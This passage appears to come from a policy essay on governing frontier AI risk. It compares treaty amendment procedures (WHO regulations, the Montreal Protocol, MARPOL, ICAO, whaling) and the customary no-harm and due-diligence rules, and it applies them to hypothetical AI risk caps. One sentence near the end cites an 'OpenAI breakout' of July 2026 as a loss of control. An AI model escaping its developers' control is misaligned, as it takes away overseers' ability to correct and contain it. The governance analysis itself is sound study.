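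Countries had until 19 July 2025 to reject the 2024 amendments. The American rejection reached the WHO two days before the deadline in a short note that gave no reasons, but Kennedy and Rubio explained the decision publicly. Besides sovereignty, they cited vague terms, too little public input, threats to free speech and privacy, and the WHO's susceptibility to political influence, above all from China. They also pointed out that the amendments would have bound the United States even though it was leaving the WHO. The complaint about public input is a little odd, because the United States had started the process in January 2022, under President Biden, with a broad package of proposals.

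Ten other states rejected the amendments. Argentina, Israel and Italy seem to have had political reasons, mostly to do with sovereignty, though they explained little in their official letters. Israel cited "the continuation of the current circumstances", and Italy's health minister gave no reason. 9colonne, an Italian news agency, reported that his government had strong reservations about the amendments' content.

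The remaining seven were Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines. They had not finished the domestic procedures, usually a parliamentary vote, that they need before accepting new international duties. Germany told the WHO that it "greatly regrets" having to reject the amendments, and the Philippines welcomed them in the note rejecting them. All seven were expected to withdraw their rejections once those procedures were complete.

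Other governments took narrower steps. Eight, including France, Ireland and South Africa, asked for the extra year. Switzerland accepted the amendments with a reservation about misinformation, citing its constitutional protection of free expression. Britain used the ten months to review the amendments and then accepted all of them, according to a written answer in the UK Parliament. China also accepted them.

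As the Swiss reservation shows, Washington could have excluded the provision on misinformation and accepted the rest, so its rejection probably owed more to its view of the WHO than to any one provision. Outright rejection is also slightly easier than a reservation, because a state making a reservation should give its reasons and the other parties can challenge it, whereas a rejection needs neither reasons nor approval.

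### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

The United States left the negotiations on the Pandemic Agreement in January 2025, when Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO. On 19 May a committee of the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, and the full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. Eleven countries abstained in the committee: Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. Slovakia had insisted on the vote, and its prime minister, Robert Fico, objected to the agreement on sovereignty grounds.

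States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to about 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. A company making 100 million vaccine doses a month would donate at least 10 million, offer up to 10 million more at affordable prices, and sell the other 80 million as it wished.

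Sovereignty matters here too, but this time it benefits poorer countries. The agreement recognises that states have sovereign rights over their biological resources, so a country where a new virus appears can bargain with samples of it. Indonesia did this in 2007, when it withheld bird flu samples because it expected foreign companies to use them to make vaccines it could not afford. Richer countries with large drug industries want fast access to pathogens without burdening their companies too heavily.

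Negotiators missed their deadline to finish the annex for the May 2026 Assembly. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and whom its advisory group should report to, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). That month one of the agreement's architects warned against further delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reports that France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, has since joined the leadership of the talks.

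After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). The new target is the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). A dispute over access and benefits has therefore held up the agreement since its adoption, and a disclaimer about lockdowns does nothing to resolve it.

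### Objections that a disclaimer does not meet

When the amendments took effect in September 2025, the WHO described itself as a secretariat "without authority to compel action by countries", according to the Ugandan newspaper New Vision. That is accurate, and it is enough to answer the fear that the WHO could order countries to act. But several other objections do not depend on the WHO having that power.

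One objection is that the WHO's advice puts pressure on governments even though it isn't legally binding. A government that ignores the advice during a declared emergency has to explain itself to its voters, and it will be blamed if people die. Other countries may also follow the advice and restrict travel from places that don't. This can leave a small country with little real choice. The declaration would also have some legal force under the Pandemic Agreement, because it would trigger the manufacturers' duty to supply the WHO. The Director-General would have to judge whether there was a "high risk" of something that had not happened yet, so the American complaint about vague terms has some merit.

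Cost is another concern. The amended Regulations require states to build up laboratories, surveillance and trained staff within five years, with possible extensions, and to maintain or increase domestic funding "as necessary". These duties are qualified by available resources, which protects a poor country from being in breach, but its health ministry may still have to move money away from problems it considers more urgent.

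The objection that seems to me the most serious is also a constitutional one. Tacit acceptance lets a government bind its country by not responding, and a parliament that takes longer than ten months to decide has no say before the deadline. A government can avoid this by rejecting first and accepting later, as Germany and Canada chose to do, but only if it wants parliament to have a say.

Distrust of the WHO is the hardest objection to deal with, because people who think an institution is dishonest will not be reassured by its promise to stay within its powers. The American position was also hard to satisfy. Kennedy and Rubio complained both that the WHO was gaining too much authority and that it was too weak to resist Chinese censorship. If a government hides an outbreak, the WHO can ask it for information and offer to help investigate, but cannot send inspectors without its permission.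 Giving the WHO that power would make it harder for China to conceal an outbreak, but would also expose the United States to the same inspections.

### What an AI treaty could learn from this

The disclaimer probably made it easier for sympathetic governments to defend the Pandemic Agreement at home. No country voted against the Agreement, though it is hard to say how much the disclaimer contributed to that. The disclaimer had little chance of persuading the US government, which had already left the talks and whose claim about lockdowns concerned the Regulations, not the Agreement.

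The clause weakened the agreement very little, since it denied the WHO a power it never had. The qualifications attached to the parties' own duties weakened it much more. An AI treaty could safely copy the disclaimer but not those qualifications. Suppose a treaty caps the risk from each state's frontier AI at 1 in 100,000 a year and adds that no international agency may give orders to a government or a developer. State A would still have to stay below the cap, using its own police and courts. If A only had to take the measures "it considers appropriate", it could run systems with a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and claim to comply.

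Supporters of a global risk limit would also have a harder argument to make than the WHO did. The WHO could truthfully reply that it had no power to order a lockdown. But a government that signed a risk limit might have to stop a company from training a model, so a similar disclaimer would be misleading. Supporters would have to argue that the restriction was worth accepting.

The right to opt out eased opposition to the amendments but also helped opponents. It gave seven friendly governments time to consult their parliaments, and it let the amendments take effect for most of the world without the United States. But it gave opponents a deadline to campaign around and an easy way to refuse publicly. With an ordinary treaty, the Trump administration could have stayed out simply by not ratifying. The administration was already hostile enough to the WHO to leave it, so the opt-out did not create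 that hostility.

An opt-out would be riskier for AI because a few states produce most of the danger. Only 11 of 196 parties rejected the health amendments, and disease surveillance in the other 185 is useful whatever those 11 do. For AI, suppose states A and B each create a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the maximum allowed, and the parties vote to lower the cap to 1 in 1,000,000. If both accept, state C's yearly exposure falls from 20 in 1,000,000 to 2 in 1,000,000. If A opts out, C's exposure falls only to 11 in 1,000,000, with A contributing 10 of the 11.

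Negotiators could at least require a state to give reasons for opting out, and they could allow parliaments more than ten months to decide. But even with the shortened timetable, the health amendments took 15 months to become binding after their adoption. For a limit on frontier AI, every extra month would leave the old cap in place while developers released more capable systems.

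## Treaty procedures that tighten limits without unanimous consent

Fifteen months is fairly quick for a treaty, but governments might need to change a limit on AI risk more often than that. Most proposals for AI treaties rely on a compute threshold, which goes out of date as developers learn to train models with less computing power. Scholefield and colleagues describe one draft treaty under which governments would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Other researchers they cite would revise it as often as every couple of months. A limit stated as a probability doesn't go out of date in the same way, but governments might still want to tighten it if safety became cheaper or if assessors found that they had underestimated the danger.

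If every party has to agree to a change, the most reluctant state decides how fast the limit tightens. Majority voting avoids this, but it may bind a state to a change it voted against, which raises the sovereignty objection again.

### Why ratification is slow

Traditionally, a treaty amendment takes effect only after a large share of the parties, usually two-thirds, have formally accepted it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, found this almost unworkable. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none gained enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 they put the changes into a new convention instead. IMO's *Conventions* explains that amending a treaty often took more acceptances than bringing it into force had, because the two-thirds requirement applied to a membership that had since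 grown.

An amendment of this kind normally binds only the states that ratify it. This fully respects a dissenter's sovereignty, but it also lets a government delay a change it dislikes by doing nothing.

### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals comes closest to letting a majority tighten a limit for everyone. Under Article 2, after experts assess the science and technology, the parties may decide to cut production or consumption of a chemical further. The secretariat must circulate any proposed cut at least six months before the meeting that considers it.

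The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries entitled to the treaty's grace period and a majority of the other parties. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice goes out. A party can lawfully avoid the decision only by leaving the treaty, which requires a year's notice.

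The protocol originally required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, according to an older text published by UNEP. That rule protected the largest users from being outvoted by states with little at stake. The current rule lets poorer countries as a group block a change, but no single country has a veto.

Governments accepted such a strong procedure partly because it covers only chemicals that the treaty already controls. To add a new one, the parties must use the ordinary amendment process, which binds only the states that ratify. They used both methods at a meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the adjustments to existing controls bound all parties from the following September, while the amendment adding new chemicals had to wait for ratifications. The parties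 have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a powerful state would react to losing a vote.

### Silence as acceptance in shipping

After its experience with the 1960 convention, the IMO turned to tacit acceptance, which the health regulations also use. Under the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), known as MARPOL, for example, any party can propose an amendment, which the IMO must circulate at least six months before governments consider it. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting must then vote to adopt it.

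For the technical annexes, silence then normally counts as consent. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object before a deadline at least ten months away, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline. A single state can opt out by declaring that it does not accept the amendment or that its express approval is necessary.

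Most amendments meet little or no objection. IMO's *Amendments To Annex I (Condition Assessment Scheme)* records that one on the inspection of oil tankers drew no objections and entered into force on schedule on 1 March 2008. Amendments now generally take 18 to 24 months to enter into force.

Opting out of a MARPOL amendment is of limited use to a shipowning country, because its ships may still have to meet the new rule when they enter foreign ports. A state that declines an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment, and MARPOL bars parties from treating the ships of non-parties more favourably than others.

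### Filed differences in aviation

Aviation standards can be changed faster, and states can avoid them more easily. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, reproduced by the legal database PacLII, the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can adopt or change technical standards by a two-thirds vote. Member states elect the Council, but most don't sit on it and so have no vote on a new standard. The standard takes effect within three months of being sent to member states, or later if the Council allows more time, unless a majority of all member states register disapproval.

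A state that finds a standard impracticable, or "deems it necessary" to have a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference. When the Council amends a standard, a state has 60 days from the amendment's adoption to give notice. ICAO then tells all the other members about the difference. Nobody reviews the state's reasons, so it keeps the final decision about its own rules, but it can't lawfully depart from the standard in secret.

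Departing from a standard can still limit where a country's aircraft may fly. Other countries must recognise an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness only if the rules behind it meet the minimum international standards. If an aircraft fell short of a standard when it was certified, its certificate must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft may enter another country only with that country's permission. An airline that wants to fly abroad therefore has a strong reason to want its government to comply.

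This would work for harms from AI systems that foreign companies offer to local users, because a government could refuse to admit those systems. It would do little about catastrophic harms that border controls cannot stop.

### Whaling under objection

Under the whaling convention of 1946, the states that a rule most needs to restrain can opt out of it. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but a government that objects within 90 days is not bound by the change. An objection also gives other governments more time to decide whether to object. After Australia objected to a rule on sperm whales, for example, the commission's secretary told governments that the rule could not take effect for a further 90 days (International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention*).

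The extra time lets a reluctant government wait to see whether a rival will comply. When the commission banned killing blue whales in the North Atlantic for five years, Iceland objected in 1954 and Denmark followed. Neither withdrew its objection, according to the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1959).

In 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium on all commercial whaling, starting with the 1985/86 season. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union objected and kept hunting. IWC's *Total catches* shows that the moratorium restrained little whaling at first. Countries reported catching 6,727 whales for 1986, including the Antarctic season that began that year. The three objectors took about 92% of them (6,176) under their objections. Most of the rest came from subsistence hunts, which the moratorium permits, and from whaling for research.

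The total fell to 669 for 1988, after the Soviet Union had stopped its Antarctic hunt and Japan, under American pressure, had given up whaling under objection. So the moratorium eventually worked fairly well, but only once the biggest objectors changed their policies. Japan still killed hundreds of whales a year under research permits. Norway, still relying on its objection, resumed commercial hunting in 1993, killing 157 whales that year and 647 in 2003.

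*End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by the campaign group EIA, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986. That figure includes research whaling and Japan's catches since it left the commission, so only some of these whales were killed under objections. The report also credits the moratorium with preventing the extinction of several species.

### The carbon-pricing vote

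The IMO's procedure faced a much harder test in October 2025. Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and governments had drafted a MARPOL amendment called the Net-Zero Framework to reduce them. It would set two tiers of gradually tightening limits on emissions from ships' fuel. Ships that exceeded the limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund used partly to help developing countries.

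In April 2025 governments approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. The United States did not attend the April meeting. The amendment still needed formal adoption in October, after which tacit acceptance would have brought it into force in late 2027.

By October the United States was campaigning hard against the framework. It called the likely economic effects "disastrous" and threatened sanctions on countries that approved it, according to PortCalls' *Shipping emissions pact fails to get approval, talks to resume next year*. It also attacked the procedure. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed switching to explicit acceptance, which MARPOL allows if governments choose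 it when they adopt an amendment. The framework would then have needed formal acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, together representing half of the world's tonnage.

That change might have been enough to defeat the framework. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), from the shipowners' association BIMCO, explains that the text contained fixed dates starting soon after the tacit acceptance period. If ratification had taken too long, some requirements might have applied retroactively.

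According to Lloyd's List, delegates were due to vote on the acceptance procedure first and then on the framework. Neither vote took place because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. The motion needed only a simple majority, but if the same 106 countries had voted on adopting the framework, its supporters would have needed 71 votes.

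American pressure clearly mattered, but it is hard to say how many votes it changed. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some countries that had backed the framework in April, including China, supported the delay. Greece and Cyprus abstained, while the rest of the EU voted against the delay. However, BIMCO thought support for the framework had been unimpressive even in April, when many states abstained. Some governments also doubted that a pollution treaty should be used to raise money, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could decide to do so.

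Even if the IMO had adopted the Net-Zero Framework, states with half of the world's tonnage could still have blocked it by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. Liberia, which has one of the largest registered fleets, was among its opponents.

Governments met again in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and once more held no vote on adoption. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026), preparatory talks had gone badly, and several delegations had argued that the relevant part of MARPOL could not contain mandatory payments. The meeting approved an outline for a new text, to be negotiated in April 2027. The new rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

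The outline is also weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the two tiers with a single path that splits in two at an unspecified later date, and leaves the new targets undecided. It would also let companies that miss their targets invest in cleaner shipping, from which they might profit, instead of paying into the fund. A group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this option. Tonga warned that the outline only postponed the main arguments to the next meeting.

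IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing the issue at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and on verifying and certifying fuels (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, because governments have to check compliance with a fuel rule. But the opponents gained a delay of about two years and a weaker draft without winning a vote on the framework itself. The parties to the nuclear safety convention made a similar choice in 2015.

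A majority procedure therefore gives less protection against a major power than one would expect from its rules. The United States didn't need a veto, because it could pressure the states whose votes would make up the two-thirds majority. It also had more reason to fight adoption than to opt out later, since its ships would probably still have faced the charge in foreign ports after an opt-out. An AI developer has no equivalent of a port it must enter, so state A might let the others adopt a tighter AI limit and then opt out.

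### Tightening an AI limit over A's objection

Suppose a treaty caps the risk from each state's frontier AI at 1 in 10,000 a year, or 10 in 100,000. A and B both run systems at that level, so C's yearly exposure is 20 in 100,000. The parties now vote to lower the cap to 1 in 100,000, and A votes against. If A and B both complied, C's exposure would fall to 2 in 100,000. The table shows what happens if B complies and A uses whatever escape each procedure gives it. (The figures are illustrative, as before.)

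| Procedure | A's escape | Earliest effect | C's yearly exposure, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | Does not ratify | When enough states ratify | 20 until then, 11 afterwards |
| Montreal adjustment | Leaves the treaty | 6 months after official notice | 2 if A stays, at least 11 if A leaves at its present risk |
| Tacit acceptance | Declares non-acceptance | 16 months after adoption | 11 |
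| Aviation standard | Files a difference | Usually within 3 months of reaching states | 11 |
| Whaling rule | Objects within 90 days | About 6 months after notice | 11 |

With A and B starting at the same level, A's opt-out again removes half of C's improvement. B might also refuse to accept a limit ten times stricter than A's and opt out as well, as Denmark did after Iceland, which would return C's exposure to 20 in 100,000. A's opt-out would undo a larger share of the improvement if B had already been careful. For example, if B's systems had carried a risk of only 2 in 100,000 under the old cap, the new cap would have cut C's exposure from 12 to 2. With A exempt, it would fall only to 11, so C would lose 90% of the gain.

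A state that opts out but hosts no developers has no immediate effect on risk. If C opted out, its exposure would still fall to 2 in 100,000, because the reductions would come from A and B. But a developer might later move to C to operate under the old cap, which could add 10 in 100,000.

Delay also adds to C's risk. In the original example, each year of waiting for the new cap adds 18 chances in 100,000, so a six-month wait adds 9 in 100,000 and a sixteen-month wait adds 24. A two-year delay like the one in shipping would add 36 in 100,000, as much risk as C would face in eighteen years with everyone under the new cap.

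Waiting for A can still be better than pressing ahead without it. Over ten years, an immediate cut that exempts A would expose C to a total risk of 110 in 100,000. If the parties waited five years and then brought A in, C's total would be the same (5 × 20 + 5 × 2). Waiting is therefore worthwhile if A joins in less than five years, provided that the cap isn't weakened to win its support and the systems don't become more dangerous in the meantime. The shipping talks give little reason to expect that the cap would stay intact, and the pace of AI progress gives little reason to expect that the systems would become no more dangerous.

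### Remedies for a powerful dissenter

Negotiators could let a lower cap take effect only once the states that host developers had accepted it. The threshold might be states with 90% of the world's frontier computing, much as MARPOL's explicit procedure uses tonnage. B would then be sure of never having to cut its risk alone. But A could block every change by withholding its acceptance, and C's exposure would stay at 20 in 100,000 instead of falling to 11. MARPOL also has an easier test, under which an amendment fails if states with half of the world's tonnage object. Even that test might give A a veto if negotiators replaced tonnage with computing power, because one country could plausibly host half of the world's computing power.

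Such a threshold makes more sense for the original treaty than for later changes, because it would ensure that A had accepted the rules for tightening the cap before those rules bound anyone.

**Expiring opt-outs.** A right to opt out could lapse after two years, without renewal. In the example, A's exemption would then expose C to a total extra risk of 18 in 100,000. If the exemption lasted fifty years, the extra risk would be about 450 in 100,000, or roughly 1 in 220. Long exemptions are a realistic concern, since Norway was still using its objection four decades after the moratorium vote. An expiring opt-out would also suit a government that only needs time for a parliamentary vote, as several did when they rejected the health amendments. A determined dissenter could still leave the treaty when its exemption ran out, but it would have had two years to negotiate and make its systems safer.

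States can also consent once to a procedure and be treated as having agreed to later changes made under it. The United States does a version of this in shipping. OpenJurist's *33 USC 1909* reproduces a federal law that lets the Secretary of State respond to proposed amendments to several of MARPOL's annexes without going to the Senate. The Senate's consent to the treaty therefore covers some later changes, although the government can still object to each one.

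For AI, a parliament would need to know how far the procedure could tighten the limits. A treaty could let a qualified majority lower the cap by at most a factor of ten in any five years, and never below 1 in 1,000,000. Adding a new kind of harm would require ratification, as adding a new chemical does under the Montreal Protocol. Country A could then hardly call the cut to 1 in 100,000 a surprise, since its own parliament would have approved the range.

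The voting rule would be harder to agree on. If each state has one vote, countries with no developers could tighten limits whose costs fall almost entirely on A and B. Also requiring a majority of developer states would protect them, but if A and B are the only two, a majority means both, so each has a veto. The double majority works for ozone because both groups have many members. With so few developer states, negotiators would probably have to offer A something, such as a longer compliance deadline, in return for giving up its veto.

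These votes would all be too slow for a threshold that needs revising every couple of months. The EU's AI Act lets officials revise its compute threshold, and a treaty could similarly let a technical body change which systems inspectors examine while governments kept control of the tolerable risk level. But the treaty would also have to say who may change the method of estimating risk. If a new method raised an estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, A would be over the limit even though no one had voted to lower it.

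## Harm across borders and the duty of due diligence

A treaty on AI risk, however its parties amend it, binds only the states that join it, whereas customary international law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law, binds a state without its signature. The main reply to the sovereignty objections is a customary rule called the no-harm rule, which requires a state to prevent significant harm from its territory to other states. A government that lets its AI developers endanger other countries and says those countries have no right to object is therefore claiming a right that sovereignty has not included since at least 1941.

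The rule requires a state to exercise due diligence, a standard of care that applies to its conduct rather than the outcome. A state that took every reasonable measure has complied even if a disaster follows. Ignoring a serious danger breaks the rule whether or not harm results.

### From smelter fumes to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate. In 1941 the tribunal held that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" to injure another by fumes, if the harm is serious and the evidence clear and convincing. A private company owned the smelter, but the tribunal held Canada responsible for making sure the smelter complied.

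The rule soon extended beyond pollution. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, because no state may "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. The court reached this decision without finding that Albania had laid the mines.

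In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained about a mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The court ruled in 2010 that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. The state must pass suitable laws and enforce them vigilantly. It must also assess an industrial project's environmental impact beforehand if the project may do significant harm across a border. Argentina proved that Uruguay had authorised the mill without first informing their joint river commission, but failed to prove that the mill had unlawfully polluted the river, and the mill stayed open.

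The court went furthest in its climate opinion of July 2025. It found that the no-harm rule applies to climate change, rejecting some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct damage from one country to another and that climate change is too diffuse. It called the standard of care for the climate "stringent", mainly because science has established the risk beyond dispute and every state faces it. It also found that when several states create a risk together, each still owes the duty, even if its share of the damage is hard to identify. A therefore could not defend itself by pointing out that half of C's exposure comes from B.

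The opinion is not binding, though Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes it as authoritative guidance on what existing law requires. It also concerns the environment, and the court did not consider AI.

### A low probability of disaster

None of these cases concerned a small chance of an enormous catastrophe. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed that situation when it set out the no-harm rule in 19 articles. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) define the risks that a state must prevent as including "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Whether a risk is covered depends on the combined effect of its probability and magnitude, so the articles cover a very small chance of disaster but not a very small chance of moderate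 harm.

The UN General Assembly "took note" of the articles (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), but states have never turned them into a treaty, so they bind a state only where they reflect customary international law. Their definition of risk has lasted, however. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, used a similar definition in a resolution on harm to the high seas and other areas beyond national jurisdiction.

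Expected deaths are a simple way to combine probability and magnitude. Suppose that A's systems carry a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected toll is

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000 deaths a year.

If A has 4% of the world's people, roughly the American share, 32,000 of those expected deaths are in A and 768,000 are outside it. A country of 10 million people has 1,000 expected deaths. These figures are averages, not forecasts, because in nearly every year nobody would die. They are also only as reliable as the probability used to calculate them. If that probability is 1 in 1,000,000, the world's total falls to 8,000.

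The split between A and everyone else matters even if the total is uncertain, because it affects which safeguards A will buy. A safeguard that costs $50 billion a year and cuts the risk by a tenth would avert 80,000 expected deaths, 3,200 of them in A. At the $5 million per life assumed earlier, that is worth $16 billion to A and $400 billion to the world. A government that counted only its own residents would reject a measure worth eight times its cost, and its voters might well approve, but the other 96% of the people at risk have no vote there.

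### What state A would have to do

If the 2001 articles applied to frontier AI, A would first need a permit system. Developers would need the government's authorisation to start a hazardous activity or make a major change to one. For AI, that would probably mean one permit for a large training run and another for release. Projects already under way would need permits too, and A would have to enforce each permit's conditions, withdrawing the permit if necessary.

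Country A would have to base each decision on an assessment of the possible harm to people, property and the environment in other countries. The developer could run the tests, but the government could not simply file the developer's safety report. It would have to designate an authority to evaluate the tests and accept responsibility for the authority's conclusions.

If the assessment showed a risk of significant harm abroad, A would have to send C the findings and the technical information behind them, then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding. Either state could ask for consultations, in which both would have to weigh the danger against the activity's benefits to A, the cost of making it safer and the possibility of doing it another way. They would also consider whether C was willing to share the cost and what standards C applied to similar activities at home, which would count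 against C if it demanded more caution from A than from its own companies.

If the talks failed, A could go ahead, although it would still have to take C's interests into account. This avoids giving the most cautious state a veto, as the trade model would, but it also means that C could go through the whole procedure and still face a risk of 1 in 10,000.

If C had reasonable grounds to suspect a danger that A had not reported, it could also start the process itself by asking A to reassess the risk and explain its conclusion. If C asked, A would have to take feasible steps to reduce the risk during the talks that followed and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable time.

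A could withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting its companies' industrial secrets. It would still have to disclose as much as it could, such as a general description of the risk and the kind of harm C might suffer. This exception is much narrower than the security exception in trade law. It would let A keep test results secret but would not excuse A from making the system safe.

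The procedure would need some changes for AI. The commission expected most projects to affect only a few states, but a global catastrophe would affect about 190. A could hardly negotiate with each of them separately, but it could notify them through an international organisation, as the commission suggests for other information exchanges that concern many states. Six months is a long wait for a developer that releases several models a year. A shorter period for minor upgrades would be reasonable, provided a developer could not split one large upgrade into many small ones.

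### How much care is enough

States were arguing about the meaning of due diligence long before Trail Smelter. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that the Confederacy used against Union merchant ships. The United States claimed compensation from Britain for failing to stop it. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States wanted "a diligence proportioned to the magnitude of the subject". The arbitrators largely accepted the American view in 1872 and criticised Britain for relying on inadequate domestic laws when it could have amended them. If the United States defended its AI policy today by saying that it had enforced its own law, it would be repeating Britain's argument.

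The care required of a state depends on the danger. The International Law Commission expects much stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement for activities that could end in catastrophe. It also expects more from a wealthy state with capable institutions than from a poor one. Both considerations support holding the United States and China to a high standard on frontier AI.

The care required of a state also increases with knowledge. The commission gives the example of a reservoir that is considered safe until an earthquake makes it dangerous or new research shows that it was always weak. Suppose A approves a system after its assessors put the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000,000, and later tests raise the estimate to 1 in 10,000. A would have to review the permit, even though neither the system nor the law had changed. The required care also increases when better safeguards become available. The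 International Court of Justice said that states should use readily available technology to address a risk, so if one laboratory found a cheap way to halve the danger, A would have difficulty explaining why it did not require other laboratories to adopt it.

A government also cannot avoid responsibility by staying ignorant, because it has a duty to find out which activities are dangerous. After the OpenAI breakout of July 2026, the US government could not easily claim that a loss of control was unforeseeable.

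Most frontier developers are private companies, but this does little to protect their governments from legal responsibility. Although a state is not responsible for everything a company does, it is responsible for its own failure to regulate the company, as the court confirmed in its climate opinion. After a 1986 fire at a warehouse of the chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not shown due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

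### Due diligence compared with a numerical limit

A numerical limit is easier to follow than a duty of care. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who compares "Speed Limit 55" with "drive safely". Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50, but drivers can obey the number and police can enforce it consistently. A global risk limit would have only part of this advantage, because catastrophic risk can't be measured as directly as speed.

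The two approaches would also permit different things. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 and a developer's system just meets it, but a cheap safeguard would reduce the risk to 1 in 1,000,000. Due diligence requires the developer to use the safeguard, while the limit does not. Suppose instead that a system still carries a risk of 1 in 20,000 after its developer has adopted every practical safeguard. The limit forbids that system, but due diligence probably allows it, since the 2001 articles concern activities that are otherwise lawful, and the commentary warns against making prevention so costly that an activity is no longer viable. If A's only effective safeguard is to stop, a limit protects C much better than due diligence does.

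A duty of due diligence is harder to evade than a precise rule. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI recall that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they stayed within the letter of the treaty. A developer might similarly design a training run to fall just below a compute threshold, but it would have more difficulty arguing that the run was careful if tests had shown the model to be dangerous. However, a flexible duty also gives a government more room to defend a poor decision as reasonable.

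A lack of due diligence may be easier to prove than a breach of a fixed limit. To show that A had exceeded a limit, C would need to prove how much risk A had created, probably from test results that A keeps secret. To show a lack of diligence, C might need only to prove that A had no permit system or had approved a model without assessing it. Argentina won part of its case against Uruguay in this way. C also would not have to wait for damage to occur. According to a commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, a state may be responsible for failing to take measures that match the risk, and other states need to prove that the failure caused harm only if they want compensation.

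C would find it harder to obtain compensation. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes two questions: whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct, and whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to hold the state responsible. If a terrorist used an AI model to design a pathogen, A might argue that the terrorist could have managed without the model. C would need to know what the model had contributed, and the attack might have destroyed the evidence.

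A numerical limit lets developers know in advance what they must achieve, while a court usually decides afterwards whether a government was careful enough. But negotiators would need years to agree on a limit and bring it into force. The no-harm rule already exists, so C could invoke it now.

### Uncertain risk and unsettled law

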